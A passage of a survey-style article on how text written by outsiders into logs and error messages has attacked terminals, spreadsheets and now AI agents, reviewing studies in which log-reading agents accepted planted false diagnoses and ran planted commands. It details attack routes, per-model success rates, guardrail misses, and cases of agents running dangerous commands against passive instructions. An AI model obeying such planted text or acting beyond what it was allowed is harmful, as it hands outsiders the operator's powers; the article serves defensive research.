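| CloudTrail, 2018 | A user with permission to create trails | Excel, after two warnings | Those of the person who opened the export | AWS documented the risk |
| Laravel Ignition, 2020 | Any visitor, if debug mode was on | PHP, through Ignition | The web application's | Ignition limited the files it would open |
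| Tomcat, 2025 | Anyone who could send a web request | A Windows console, and an administrator who fell for the trick | The administrator's | Apache repaired Tomcat |

Moore thought responsibility "should rest on the actual terminal emulator". An administrator uses dozens of command-line tools and cannot be sure that each one strips escape sequences, but all their output passes through the terminal. ush.it (2010) agreed that the underlying fault lay with terminals, and added that programs that fail to clean their output make the fault matter in practice.

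Some makers of recording software have used the same reasoning to do nothing. DokuWiki, a program for running wikis, could export a value that a spreadsheet would treat as a formula. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the flaw as disputed because the vendor replied that "this is not a security problem in DokuWiki". The developers of Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, did not consider it serious that their command-line tool printed escape sequences unfiltered. That flaw had a CVE number but went unfixed until Leadbeater wrote a fix, which G-Research says appeared in version 1.26. Leadbeater also advises people to avoid a terminal called Terminology, whose author does not regard its vulnerable default behaviour as a security issue.

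The viewer is better placed than the recorder to handle dangerous text safely. A recorder's developer cannot know whether someone will open the log in a terminal, a browser or a spreadsheet, and text that is harmless in one may be an instruction in another. Apache's filter for control characters would not have stopped a spreadsheet formula, which uses only printable characters. A recorder that removed everything dangerous to any possible viewer would destroy much of what investigators need. Fixing the viewer also protects people from existing records, including those written by programs that nobody maintains any more.

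There is still a good case for cleaning text when it is logged. Most people expect a log to be safe to open, and many of them use old or badly configured terminals. A change to Apache's logging protects all of them once the server's owner installs it, without anyone having to find and update every terminal. An attacker then needs a mistake in both the logging program and the terminal, instead of just one of them. The history of terminal vulnerabilities favours protecting both, mainly because new programs kept repeating each mistake for more than twenty years.

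### Why escaping works when the reader has a fixed grammar

A terminal uses a fixed, limited set of rules to determine which characters begin an instruction. On most terminals, an escape sequence has to start with the escape character, so a log viewer can replace that character with a visible stand-in before it sends the line to the screen. The terminal then has no sequence to carry out, whatever else the line contains, and the administrator can still see what the visitor sent. The viewer does not have to recognise known attacks or guess whether the visitor meant harm.

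Browsers similarly treat an angle bracket as the start of a tag, including the tag that introduces a script. If the log viewer replaces each bracket with the code for displaying one, the browser shows the bracket and does not run the script. Reading Apport's database field as JSON would be safe for a slightly different reason, since JSON's grammar contains no commands.

The program that escapes the text and the program that displays it must interpret it by the same rules. Leadbeater found that less, a common tool for paging through text, used a different rule from most terminals for where one kind of escape sequence ended, which an attacker could exploit. A few terminals also accept control characters that most others ignore, so a filter designed for the usual ones would not protect all users. Leadbeater therefore urged developers to copy exactly the parsing rules of the VT100, the physical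 terminal that most emulators nominally imitate. The HTML standard similarly specifies how browsers must handle even invalid input, because differences between them can let scripts through.

Escaping has no effect on what a program does with text after parsing it correctly. Apport used the package name in a crash file to choose a script. The name was plain text, so reading it as JSON would not have removed the danger. Escaping also leaves ordinary words unchanged, including a readable sentence typed in place of a username.

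## The theoretical case that agents inherit and enlarge the problem

Escaping protects a terminal or a browser because a program can know in advance which characters begin an instruction. An agent can act on an ordinary sentence, which contains no such characters. Security researchers have used this difference to argue that agents reading diagnostic data will suffer from the older flaws in a form that is harder to repair. The argument has four premises:

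1. Useful diagnostic data contains text that outsiders chose.
2. A language model receives that text in the same stream as its instructions.
3. No fixed grammar marks where an instruction begins, so no program can reliably escape the text.
4. The agent has powers that the outsider lacks.

If all four are true, an outsider can use the agent's powers by getting text into a record. Finding out how often this would work requires experiments.

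The argument consists of two claims. The first, inheritance, is that an attack reaches agents by the same route it took to earlier readers, such as an administrator's terminal. An outsider gets text into a record, and something with more power than the outsider then reads it. The second, enlargement, is that agents also make the attack easier, harder to fix or more damaging. Inheritance could be true without enlargement, since an agent might receive the same text as the terminal and be harder to fool.

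### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The idea of borrowed power long predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

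Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in the directory, and "no way to keep them apart". It acted as the user's deputy but used a permission the user did not have. Checking the file name would not have solved this. A rule against naming files in that directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever somebody added one.

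Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would not have a capability for them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) lists three ways an agent differs from Hardy's compiler. The agent's model chooses actions probabilistically, based on the text it has read. The agent's authority may come from a chain of people, companies and other agents. And the attacker's request arrives inside a document or a tool's output, whereas the compiler received an explicit request from its user.

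### Does an agent need the outsiders' text?

In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) describe an agent they built to investigate visits to a decoy cloud storage area set up to attract intruders. They say the adversary writes part of the cloud telemetry, because providers record file names and user-agent strings exactly as the visitor supplied them. They think providers are right to do so. A decoy that accepts uploads increases the risk, since an intruder who suspects a trap can choose file names for the defender's agent to read.

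One objection is that an agent could often work without this text. For example, it can count failed logins without seeing the usernames. Manivannan and Alharthi's system groups events into sessions using only fields that the provider generates, although their prototype does not yet protect the model from the other fields. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to mask outsiders' text, assuming that such text matters little for diagnosing incidents.

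That assumption is more plausible for some tasks than others. An agent looking for a full disk has little use for usernames, but one investigating an intrusion or a crash may need the text that logging guidance tells developers to keep. Researchers can measure how much each task depends on such text by masking it and checking how much worse the agent does.

### One stream for instructions and data

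*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper compared processing text a model retrieves, such as web pages or emails, to executing arbitrary code. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on test applications built with GPT-4 and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, using pages stored on their own computers so that no real user would see them.

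They demonstrated that the route existed but did not measure how often it worked. One result suggests that attacking through logs may be difficult. When they planted text in software packages to influence a code-completion tool, it worked much less well inside larger applications, where the tool had more code to draw on besides the planted text. Similarly, an outsider's text in a log is usually a small fragment among many other records.

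*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a general explanation of why this attack route exists. According to the article, a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, and "there is only ever 'next token'". Everything in the model's context forms one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts what comes next.

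Developers do label the parts of that sequence, for example by marking a log as a tool's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful but says they do not create a hard security boundary. A model learns to respect them in training, and nothing outside the model forces it to. This premise holds for most current models but might not hold for future ones. Researchers have experimented with models that represent instructions and data differently from the first layer onwards.

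### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, a website pastes a visitor's text into a command, and the database runs part of that text as if it were the website's own instructions. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. NetBSD's constant templates for log messages worked on the same principle. David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, after a decade of data leaks led developers to adopt better defaults.

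David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it can lead people to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. A parameterised query works because the database handles commands and values differently, but a model has no separate place to put the value. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much either, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. David C therefore prefers Hardy's term and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that developers can reduce the risk and limit the damage but should not expect to remove the flaw.

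Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove something similar. Suppose an observer sees only a model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so the observer can always be right only if there is no overlap. At the input there clearly is some, because the same words occur in both. For three models' vocabularies, Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of developers' instructions also appeared in a collection of users' messages. For the model's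 later layers, where it has taken context into account, the proof assumes overlap.

Second, untrusted text enters the same computation that decides whether to use a tool. Third, an attacker can word the same content in unlimited ways and training covers only a finite number of them, so training cannot guarantee that the model will make the same decision for every wording.

The theorem rules out a particular kind of guarantee, but it doesn't prove that every model will fail. When Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models, both refused every time. The theorem also doesn't cover systems in which a separate program decides whether the model may use a tool.

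The theorem also has little bearing on an attacker who simply puts a clearly written lie in diagnostic data. Its property requires only that texts with the same meaning lead to the same decision, however they are worded. A model could meet that standard perfectly and still believe a false explanation of a fault, because a false explanation has a different meaning from a true one. An agent that investigates faults has to let the meaning of the evidence affect what it does.

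### Can training teach a model to discount planted text?

Developers can train models to give their own instructions priority over anything in a tool's output. Surapani and colleagues accept that this reduces how often models propose unauthorised actions, but they object to relying on it alone because the protection is probabilistic and nobody can verify it for every possible input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. The evidence is that attackers have already defeated many such defences.

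How far training lowers the success rate has to be measured, and the result can change with each new model and with whether the test lets the attacker adapt. A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may do worse against somebody who sees each failure and tries again. An outsider writing into a company's logs usually gets much less feedback, because the agent's response stays inside the company. David C adds that an attacker will probably need several attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal the attack early.

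*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents often need to follow instructions in a tool's output, for instance when they learn to use a service from its documentation. Diagnostic data can also contain instructions an agent needs. A genuine error message may name a missing package and advise installing it, so an agent taught the simpler rule of ignoring every instruction in a tool's output would be worse at repairs. The agent has to decide whether the advice came from the program or from an outsider whose text the program quoted.

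### Can developers take the powers away?

An agent that can only read logs cannot change a server. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in network and IT operations and classifies them by how much authority they have, separating permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes the resulting recommendation that the model should draft a change, which must then pass checks the model cannot bypass before it is applied.

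David C repeats a stricter rule from a discussion between two software developers, that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. This is workable for an agent sorting emails from strangers, but an agent that reads failed logins would have the privileges of an anonymous visitor, so it could not repair the server. Designers can relax the rule by putting controls between the model and its tools, as in CaMeL, which runs a model's plan through a program that enforces a security policy. Experiments can measure how much useful work an agent still does under such limits.

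Hardy's capabilities would help with part of the problem. Surapani and colleagues write that a system built entirely on them would remove the confused deputy problem, though they found no agent framework that applies them throughout. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which used the wrong permission, an agent misled about the cause of a fault may use the permission its owner intended, on the server it was supposed to repair. Capabilities would confine the damage to that server but would not prevent the bad repair.

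In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, a property that limits how untrusted data may influence trusted operations. An agent that chooses a repair based on a log lets outsiders' text influence a trusted operation by design, unless something removes that text first.

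*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "confused deputy" to security analyst models too. If such a model has no tools, the attacker borrows its credibility with the security staff.

### What could make agents worse than older readers

The attacks on Eterm and Laravel Ignition depended on exact syntax, but plausible prose may be enough to attack a language model. Greshake and colleagues reported that their planted text often worked on the first attempt, and they left in the spelling mistakes to show that it didn't have to be exact. Sometimes the text gave only a goal, and the model worked out how to pursue it. But prose is less reliable than the right escape sequence, which works every time on a vulnerable terminal. The same sentence may work on a model once and fail the next time.

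The older flaws also had definite repairs. Log4j's maintainers deleted message lookups, and Ubuntu stopped Apport from evaluating a database field as code. But removing an agent's ability to understand sentences would make it useless for reading logs. This is probably the strongest argument that agents enlarge the problem. Easier deployment of repairs may partly offset it, because a company that hosts a model can replace it for all its customers at once, whereas many users kept vulnerable copies of Log4j long after the repair.

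An outsider may also be able to trigger the agent. Pasquini and colleagues note that errors often set off the alerts that start an investigation, and outsiders can cause errors. The same activity can therefore put text into the records and cause an agent to read them. Laravel Ignition already let a visitor trigger both steps, so the problem predates agents, but agents could make it more common because companies set them up to respond to errors automatically.

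Finally, an agent's summary can make planted text seem more credible than it did in the log. A reader of the original entry can see that a claim came from the username field, but the agent may present it as a finding. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, agents often added accurate details about the system to the attacker's false diagnosis, which made the diagnosis more convincing. Manivannan and Alharthi worry that analysts will believe fabricated evidence in a report because the rest of the report is well supported.

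An agent's output may go to another agent. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and the inbox contains a message requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the user had allowed it only to read. The second agent has valid credentials and makes the payment. Something similar could happen when one agent diagnoses a fault and another repairs it. Finding out whether engineers approve more bad repairs because an agent has endorsed them would require studying people as well as models.

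### A reader that can recognise an attack

Unlike a terminal, which cannot recognise a hostile escape sequence and simply carries it out, an agent can notice that a username contains advice on server maintenance, refuse to follow it and alert someone. If agents did this reliably, they would be safer readers than many of the programs they replaced, and the argument that they enlarge the problem would be much weaker.

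Experiments by Pasquini and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Agents usually flagged conventional prompt injections as suspicious, but they often accepted a false explanation of a fault, even though such explicit advice on the repair does not belong in a log. The experiments mainly used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, so the result may not hold for the agents companies use now.

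Having a second model inspect the records first may not solve the problem. Greshake and colleagues argued that a model capable enough to interpret a disguised instruction may also follow it, while a simpler model may miss it. The value of detection depends on how often the model catches real attacks and how often it flags legitimate records. To prevent damage, the warning must also arrive before the agent changes the server.

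## Controlled experiments on agents that diagnose and repair systems

Two studies measured how often agents that repair systems act on planted text. Pasquini and colleagues tested the whole attack, from an outsider's web requests to the repair the agent proposed. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) put instructions directly into cloud records, without testing how an outsider would get them there, and covered more models, most of them newer. Both studies found that agents often accepted the attacker's repair. In Shah's study, the rate ranged from zero to nearly nine in ten, depending on the model and on whether the user had allowed the agent to apply fixes.

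### The outsider and the three test applications

Pasquini and colleagues, from RSAC Labs and George Mason University, posted the first version of their study in August 2025 and presented a larger one at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The attack they studied requires only that a company uses an AIOps agent, has a public website or programming interface, and records some of what visitors send. The attacker is an ordinary visitor who doesn't know which model or agent the company uses, or whether an engineer approves repairs. The visitor tries to make the agent weaken the system during a "repair", and then to break in through the weakness. Pasquini and colleagues assumed that the company had never heard of this kind of attack, so the agents in the main tests had no defence against it.

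The team ran its tests in AIOpsLab, a collection of applications, agents and faults that Microsoft proposed for evaluating AIOps. The tests used all three applications, which are a social network (SocialNet), an online shop (AstronomyShop) and a hotel booking site (HotelReservation). Like many large commercial websites, each consists of many small programs that call one another.

Of the two agent designs, ReAct alternates between reasoning and using a tool, while Flash adds supervision of the workflow and can take past failures into account. Both could read logs, metrics and traces, run commands on the system and submit a diagnosis with a repair. Each design ran once with OpenAI's GPT-4o and once with its GPT-4.1, and had 35 rounds to finish.

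The attacker wanted one of three harmful repairs:

- installing software from a source the attacker controls, which lets the attacker run any code;
- replacing a program with an older version that has a known security flaw;
- weakening the configuration, for example by switching internal health checks to an unencrypted connection.

The team tested every combination of three applications, two designs, two models and three repairs. It ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and rebuilt the application on fresh machines before each trial. An alert went off when the application returned more than 100 errors within a minute, and the attacker's requests alone were enough to cause that. The applications had no other fault, so the correct diagnosis was that somebody was sending a large number of bad requests.

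### Nine in ten trials ended with the attacker's repair

The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, meaning the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted.

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, decided whether the two repairs matched. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes. A judge that was wrong 14% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing that check, but o4-mini was probably much more accurate than that, because comparing two short descriptions of a repair is easy. More importantly, the measure covers only the agent's answer. An engineer might reject the repair, or the installation might fail, so 90% is not the share of companies that an attacker would have broken into.

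The attack's success rate varied more by application than by agent design. It succeeded in 97% of trials on SocialNet, 92% on AstronomyShop and 82% on HotelReservation. By agent, the rates were 91% for ReAct and 89% for Flash. The rates for the three harmful repairs were also close, between 88% and 93%.

AstronomyShop was easier to attack than HotelReservation, even though less of the attacker's text reached its telemetry. On average, 100 of the attacker's requests produced about 75 entries containing the planted text on SocialNet, 22 on HotelReservation and only five or six on AstronomyShop. The difference lay in how the text appeared in the records. HotelReservation put outsiders' text only into traces, and only as part of a web address, where standard URL encoding garbled it. Agents that read it often ignored it. AstronomyShop kept the text readable but also produced a lot of telemetry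 that outsiders could not influence, and the agent sometimes finished without opening an affected record.

The team sorted the failed attacks by cause. Its breakdown lists 20 failures, two more than a 90% success rate implies, but the difference is too small to affect the overall findings. In nine of the 20, the planted text never reached the agent. In seven, the agent read the text and ignored all or part of it. Agents recognised an attack in only four. Most failures resulted from how the application kept its records or what the agent happened to read.

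### The newer model resisted more, mainly where the text was garbled

GPT-4.1 accepted the attacker's repair in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are safer, because they are more likely to notice that the planted text is out of place.

The detailed results in the first version of the study, which covered SocialNet and HotelReservation in 120 trials, suggest a narrower conclusion, that the models differed mainly on HotelReservation. On SocialNet, GPT-4o accepted the repair in all 30 trials and GPT-4.1 in 28. On HotelReservation, where the text arrived garbled, GPT-4o accepted it in 28 of 30 trials and GPT-4.1 in 21. GPT-4.1 also took longer there, averaging 16 to 29 rounds depending on the setup, against 11 to 13 for GPT-4o. Some of its trials may have reached the limit of 35 rounds, which counted as a failure for the attacker.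 Two models from one company are also too few to establish a trend.

The kind of alert mattered little. When the team replaced the alert for web errors with one for failed logins, the attack succeeded in all ten trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, the pair that had resisted best. The attack also succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with no alert, where the agent inspected the system on a schedule. An attacker therefore doesn't have to trigger the investigation, although doing so probably helps.

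### Ordinary injections never worked

In a CyberWire interview, *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini said that before the team tried false diagnoses, it used standard prompt injections, which give the agent a new task, and that their success rate was "almost zero".

For comparison, the researchers collected ten such injections from public sources and delivered them in the same way as the main attack. They used the combination that had been easiest to attack, ReAct with GPT-4o on SocialNet, and turned off the model's external safeguards. None of the injections succeeded. In 53.6% of runs, the agent identified the text as malicious, usually blaming a bot or an intruder, and proposed countermeasures such as limiting requests from suspicious addresses. In 42.9%, it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, and in 3.6% it ran out of rounds.

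The percentages come from 28 runs, so the tests could have missed a success rate of a few per cent. Even so, the same model, in the same agent and reading the same logs, resisted every attempt to give it a new task but accepted the main attack's false account of the fault in every trial.

Many tests of prompt injection measure whether a model resists a new task. Their scores are of little use for choosing a model that won't accept a false cause when it runs a repair agent. The three commercial and academic detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tried had a similar gap. Two flagged none of the false diagnoses and the third flagged 15%, though none raised a false alarm.

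### True details in a false diagnosis

In one of the runs where an agent added accurate details to the false diagnosis, it looked up the web server's exact version and claimed that this version was too old for the site's encryption settings. The version number was correct, and the attacker had not supplied it.

Other diagnoses in the first version also make the attacker's claim read like the work of a careful colleague. In one, the agent says the trouble began after a recent restart of the web server and cites "specific trace records and logs" in support. In another, it attributes the attacker's claim to the traces it had collected, then sensibly advises engineers to try the change in a test environment before using it on the live site.

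The same version includes one agent's notes from before and after it read the planted text. The agent first noted that the metrics showed nothing unusual and decided to look through the logs of several services. After reading the first log, which contained the planted text, it wrote that the cause was now known and that a repair had been suggested. It then went straight to submitting its answer without reading the other logs.

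An engineer reviewing such a diagnosis might well check the version number first, find that it is right, and trust the rest more as a result. Checking the causal claim takes longer, and engineers use the agent to save that time. Pasquini recommended in the CyberWire interview that a person confirm any high-stakes operation. This would certainly stop some attacks, but how many is unknown because the study did not show engineers the diagnoses. An approval step is likely to work better if the engineer sees the original log entry next to the diagnosis, with the outsider-controlled field marked.

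The trials also don't show what happens when there is a real fault. The agent might find the real cause and discard the false one, or it might combine the two.

### LogJack: 42 records and eight models

Shah, an Amazon employee who did the research independently, wrote 42 records and stored them in Amazon's cloud. The records imitate application logs, error reports, automated build output, account activity records and the logs of small programs that run on demand. Thirty-two contain a planted command that would, for example, widen an account's permissions, copy data elsewhere or run the attacker's code. The other ten are harmless.

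Shah argues that any user whose input causes an application error can get text into logs like these, but did not test this. Some of the records are whole incident reports with a section on the repair, which an outsider would find much harder to produce than an odd username. The results are best read as showing what an agent does once a convincing record is in the log.

The agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The tools for running commands were simulated: they recorded what the agent tried to run and carried out none of it. A trial ended at the first dangerous command, or after eight turns. Each model worked under three sets of instructions:

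- *Active*: the agent helps to investigate problems and can run commands to investigate and fix them.
- *Passive*: the same, but the agent must only report its findings and must not apply fixes.
- *Encouraged*: the agent must use its tools, and should apply a fix directly once it has found one.

With 32 planted records and five repetitions, each model went through 160 trials under each set of instructions. The main measure is how often the agent's first dangerous command was the planted one, word for word. The wider measure, which Shah calls influence, counts any dangerous command, including one the model composed itself. These are the results from April 2026:

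| Model | Planted command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Model noticed the injection, active | Planted command, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
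| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

The most important result is the large difference between models. In this test, Llama 3.3 ran the planted command in most trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran it, so no general claim about agents following logs would fit both models.

Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.9% to 91.2% for Llama's rate and 0% to 2.3% for Sonnet's. Shah calculated these intervals as if the 160 trials were independent, but the trials were five attempts at each of the same 32 records. The intervals estimate how the models would do if Shah reran the test on these records, and the rates could differ by much more on records written by somebody else. For example, SC Media reports that Ghostjacking, a demonstration by the security company Tenet, worked on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the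 same model Shah tested.

GPT-4o is the only model tested in both studies. It proposed the attacker's repair in 96% of Pasquini and colleagues' trials but ran the planted command in 52.5% of Shah's. Much of the gap may come from how the studies defined success, because proposing an equivalent repair is a less strict criterion than running an exact command as the first dangerous step. The studies also used different records and agents, so comparing the two rates cannot show which attack was stronger.

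Six of the 32 records would have led to code execution. Six of the eight models ran the planted command from at least some of these records under the active instructions, and Llama and Gemini each ran it in 29 of 30 trials. The two Claude models never ran it under any instructions.

### What the wider measure adds

Devstral ran the planted command in 15.6% of trials but ran some dangerous command in 57.5%. Sonnet never ran the planted command but ran some dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. Shah interprets the extra commands as the model's own attempts to investigate or make repairs, influenced by the planted context.

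Sonnet ran no dangerous command in 50 trials with the ten harmless records, so the planted text probably caused most of its 19.4% rate. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18% of trials with harmless records, slightly more than the 15.6% with planted ones. Its overall rate is therefore not evidence that planted text made it more dangerous, although it ran the planted command itself in 8.8% of trials. Shah's program identified dangerous commands by matching patterns that Shah had not validated, and some of the commands it flagged may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

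Shah concludes that noticing an injection and resisting it are separate abilities, citing Sonnet, which noticed the injection in 115 of 160 trials and still ran 31 dangerous commands. The totals don't prove this, because Sonnet missed the injection in the other 45 trials and all 31 commands could have come from those. Opus's figures allow the same explanation.

Gemini provided better evidence when it identified a record as suspicious, removed the part of the command that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest. This changed a setting on a production system, so Gemini did part of what the attacker wanted even though it had recognised the attack. Devstral ran one planted command in all five trials with that record. Before running it, Devstral explained that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

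### Telling the agent not to apply fixes

Most of the problem disappeared when one sentence in the user's instructions asked for a report and forbade repairs. Seven of the eight models then ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, and four of them never ran it.

Llama still ran it in 30% of cases. Under the same instructions, it ran no dangerous commands when the records were harmless, so something in the planted records caused the violations, rather than a general failure to follow the user's instructions.

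The passive instructions also make the agent an adviser. Shah counted commands but did not examine the reports, so a model with a rate of 0% could still have recommended the planted repair. Pasquini and colleagues counted such a recommendation as a success for the attacker.

Encouraging the agent to act had an inconsistent effect. On the six records that would have led to code execution, GPT-4o's count rose from 22 of 30 trials to 28, but Llama's fell from 29 to 19. The encouraging instructions differ from the active ones in several ways, and Shah does not explain Llama's drop.

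### Dangerous commands without an attacker

The harmless records describe realistic errors and contain no planted instruction. Some are reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved, including the steps they took. These reports require no action, but a model that treats the steps as instructions will run them again.

Under the active instructions, Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials with these records. Opus did so in 9, Devstral in 2, and GPT-4o and Gemini in 1 each; the other three models never did. Encouragement raised Devstral's count to 6 and lowered Llama's to 14. With the passive instructions, no model ran dangerous commands.

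Llama's 44% shows that treating logs as instructions is a fault even when no attacker is involved. An agent that repeats last month's repair could restart a healthy service or reopen access that somebody has since closed. A company could test for this fault without writing any attacks, by giving its agent old incident reports and watching what it does. Fixing it would probably also reduce the risk from planted instructions, but only partly. Gemini almost never acted on harmless records, yet it ran the planted command in more than half of the trials that contained one.

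Ten records are a small sample, and the active instructions allowed the agent to fix things. A configuration change in response to a real, unresolved error might be what the user wanted, even if it matches Shah's patterns for dangerous actions. That objection is weaker for the incidents that were already over.

### Guardrails that scanned the same records

A guardrail is a separate filter that scans the text going into or out of a model. Shah passed each record through four guardrails, which recorded their verdicts but blocked nothing, so they did not affect the models' results.

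| Guardrail | Planted records flagged | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock guardrail | Not applicable | Does not inspect the output of tools |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 | |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0 of 32 | |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32 | Also flagged one harmless record |

The AWS entry may be the most useful to a company that already pays for such a filter. The guardrail missed the planted text because it did not scan the place where an agent receives logs. A customer could easily assume that "prompt injection protection" covers everything the model reads.

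Shah reports that checking the commands an agent proposes worked better than checking the records it reads, because dangerous commands have recognisable features. Shah gives no rates to support this comparison. Shah also reported the findings to the vendors, and Google replied that its bug bounty programme does not cover bypasses of its safety guardrails, however serious.

### The same text in a document, a log and a live error message

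Neither study tested a commercial agent, and most of the models already have successors. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap with an October 2026 experiment on agents that write and repair software, including two commercial products.

The attacker here is a colleague, or someone who has taken over a colleague's component, such as the server that a developer's program has to call. The developer's agent calls the server while fixing a failed test, and the server returns an error message containing a planted instruction. The server's owner is allowed to report errors but not to access the developer's files or passwords, so an agent that follows the instruction is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

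One part of the study bears directly on logs. Fu and colleagues took identical planted text and put it in three places: a document about debugging, a log connected with the fault, and a live error message that the server returned in answer to the agent's own request. The task told the agent to read the material each time, so the text always reached the model. With three harmful actions and 15 repetitions, each model went through 45 trials per place:

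| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Live error message | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The models responded to the same text very differently depending on where it appeared. Both trusted it more in diagnostic data than in a document, as one might expect of agents looking for a cause and a repair. This suggests that tests with web pages or documents understate the danger for agents that read logs and error messages.

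The middle row is the relevant one for an outsider, who can get a fragment into a log but does not normally control a server that the agent depends on. An error message from the company's own server may also quote an outsider's input. That case falls between the second and third rows, and Fu and colleagues did not test it.

The researchers also tested ten kinds of attack through live error messages on two products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both set to run commands without approval. The attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. In a simple research agent, the same models had followed the planted text in 84.7% and 98.0% of trials, respectively, so the products added protection, but unevenly. Both products refused two of the ten harmful actions every time and carried out two others every time, and further tests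 showed that the refusals were unreliable. The trials used a small to-do application and fake passwords, so the rates may differ in a large company's code.

Finally, Fu and colleagues tested two written warnings on the research agent. A general reminder that error messages may contain unsafe instructions left the attack's success rate at 94.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed policy that listed forbidden kinds of action cut it to 6.0% and 11.3%. But the policy also stopped legitimate work. Sonnet completed 60.7% of comparable harmless tasks under it and GPT-5.4-mini 20.7%, compared with 100% and 88.7% under the general reminder. Shah's ban on applying fixes presumably also stops legitimate work, but *LogJack* did not measure this.

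The policy worked cleanly against one attack, in which the server's error message made the agent rebuild and retest the program up to 100 times. When the attack succeeded, it multiplied the agent's use of the model by a factor of 491 to 4,755. A rule against open-ended or dictated retries reduced the success rate to zero for both models. It blocked no harmless tasks, because it still allowed the agent to rebuild the program once.

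## Controlled experiments on models that classify and summarise logs

An agent that repairs systems can change a server or persuade an engineer to change it. A security analyst model often can do neither, so planted text does harm by making its judgment wrong. An attacker may want to hide an intrusion, or to make harmless activity look like an attack to waste staff time or cast suspicion on another person.

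### Four kinds of planted text and three tasks

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as a security analyst. The attacker is an ordinary outsider, as in Pasquini and colleagues' study. This attacker knows that a model reads the logs but does not know what instructions the developers gave it.

Pandey and Bhujang generated the logs with a program they wrote. Each test used 200 entries, of which 120 recorded an attack, such as an attempted SQL injection or a run of guessed passwords. In each of those 120, they planted text in one field that an outsider could control. They left the other 80 unchanged. The model read one entry at a time and classified it, summarised it or recommended a response. The attacker succeeded if the model labelled an attack benign, wrote a summary that left it out or played it down, or advised doing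 nothing about it.

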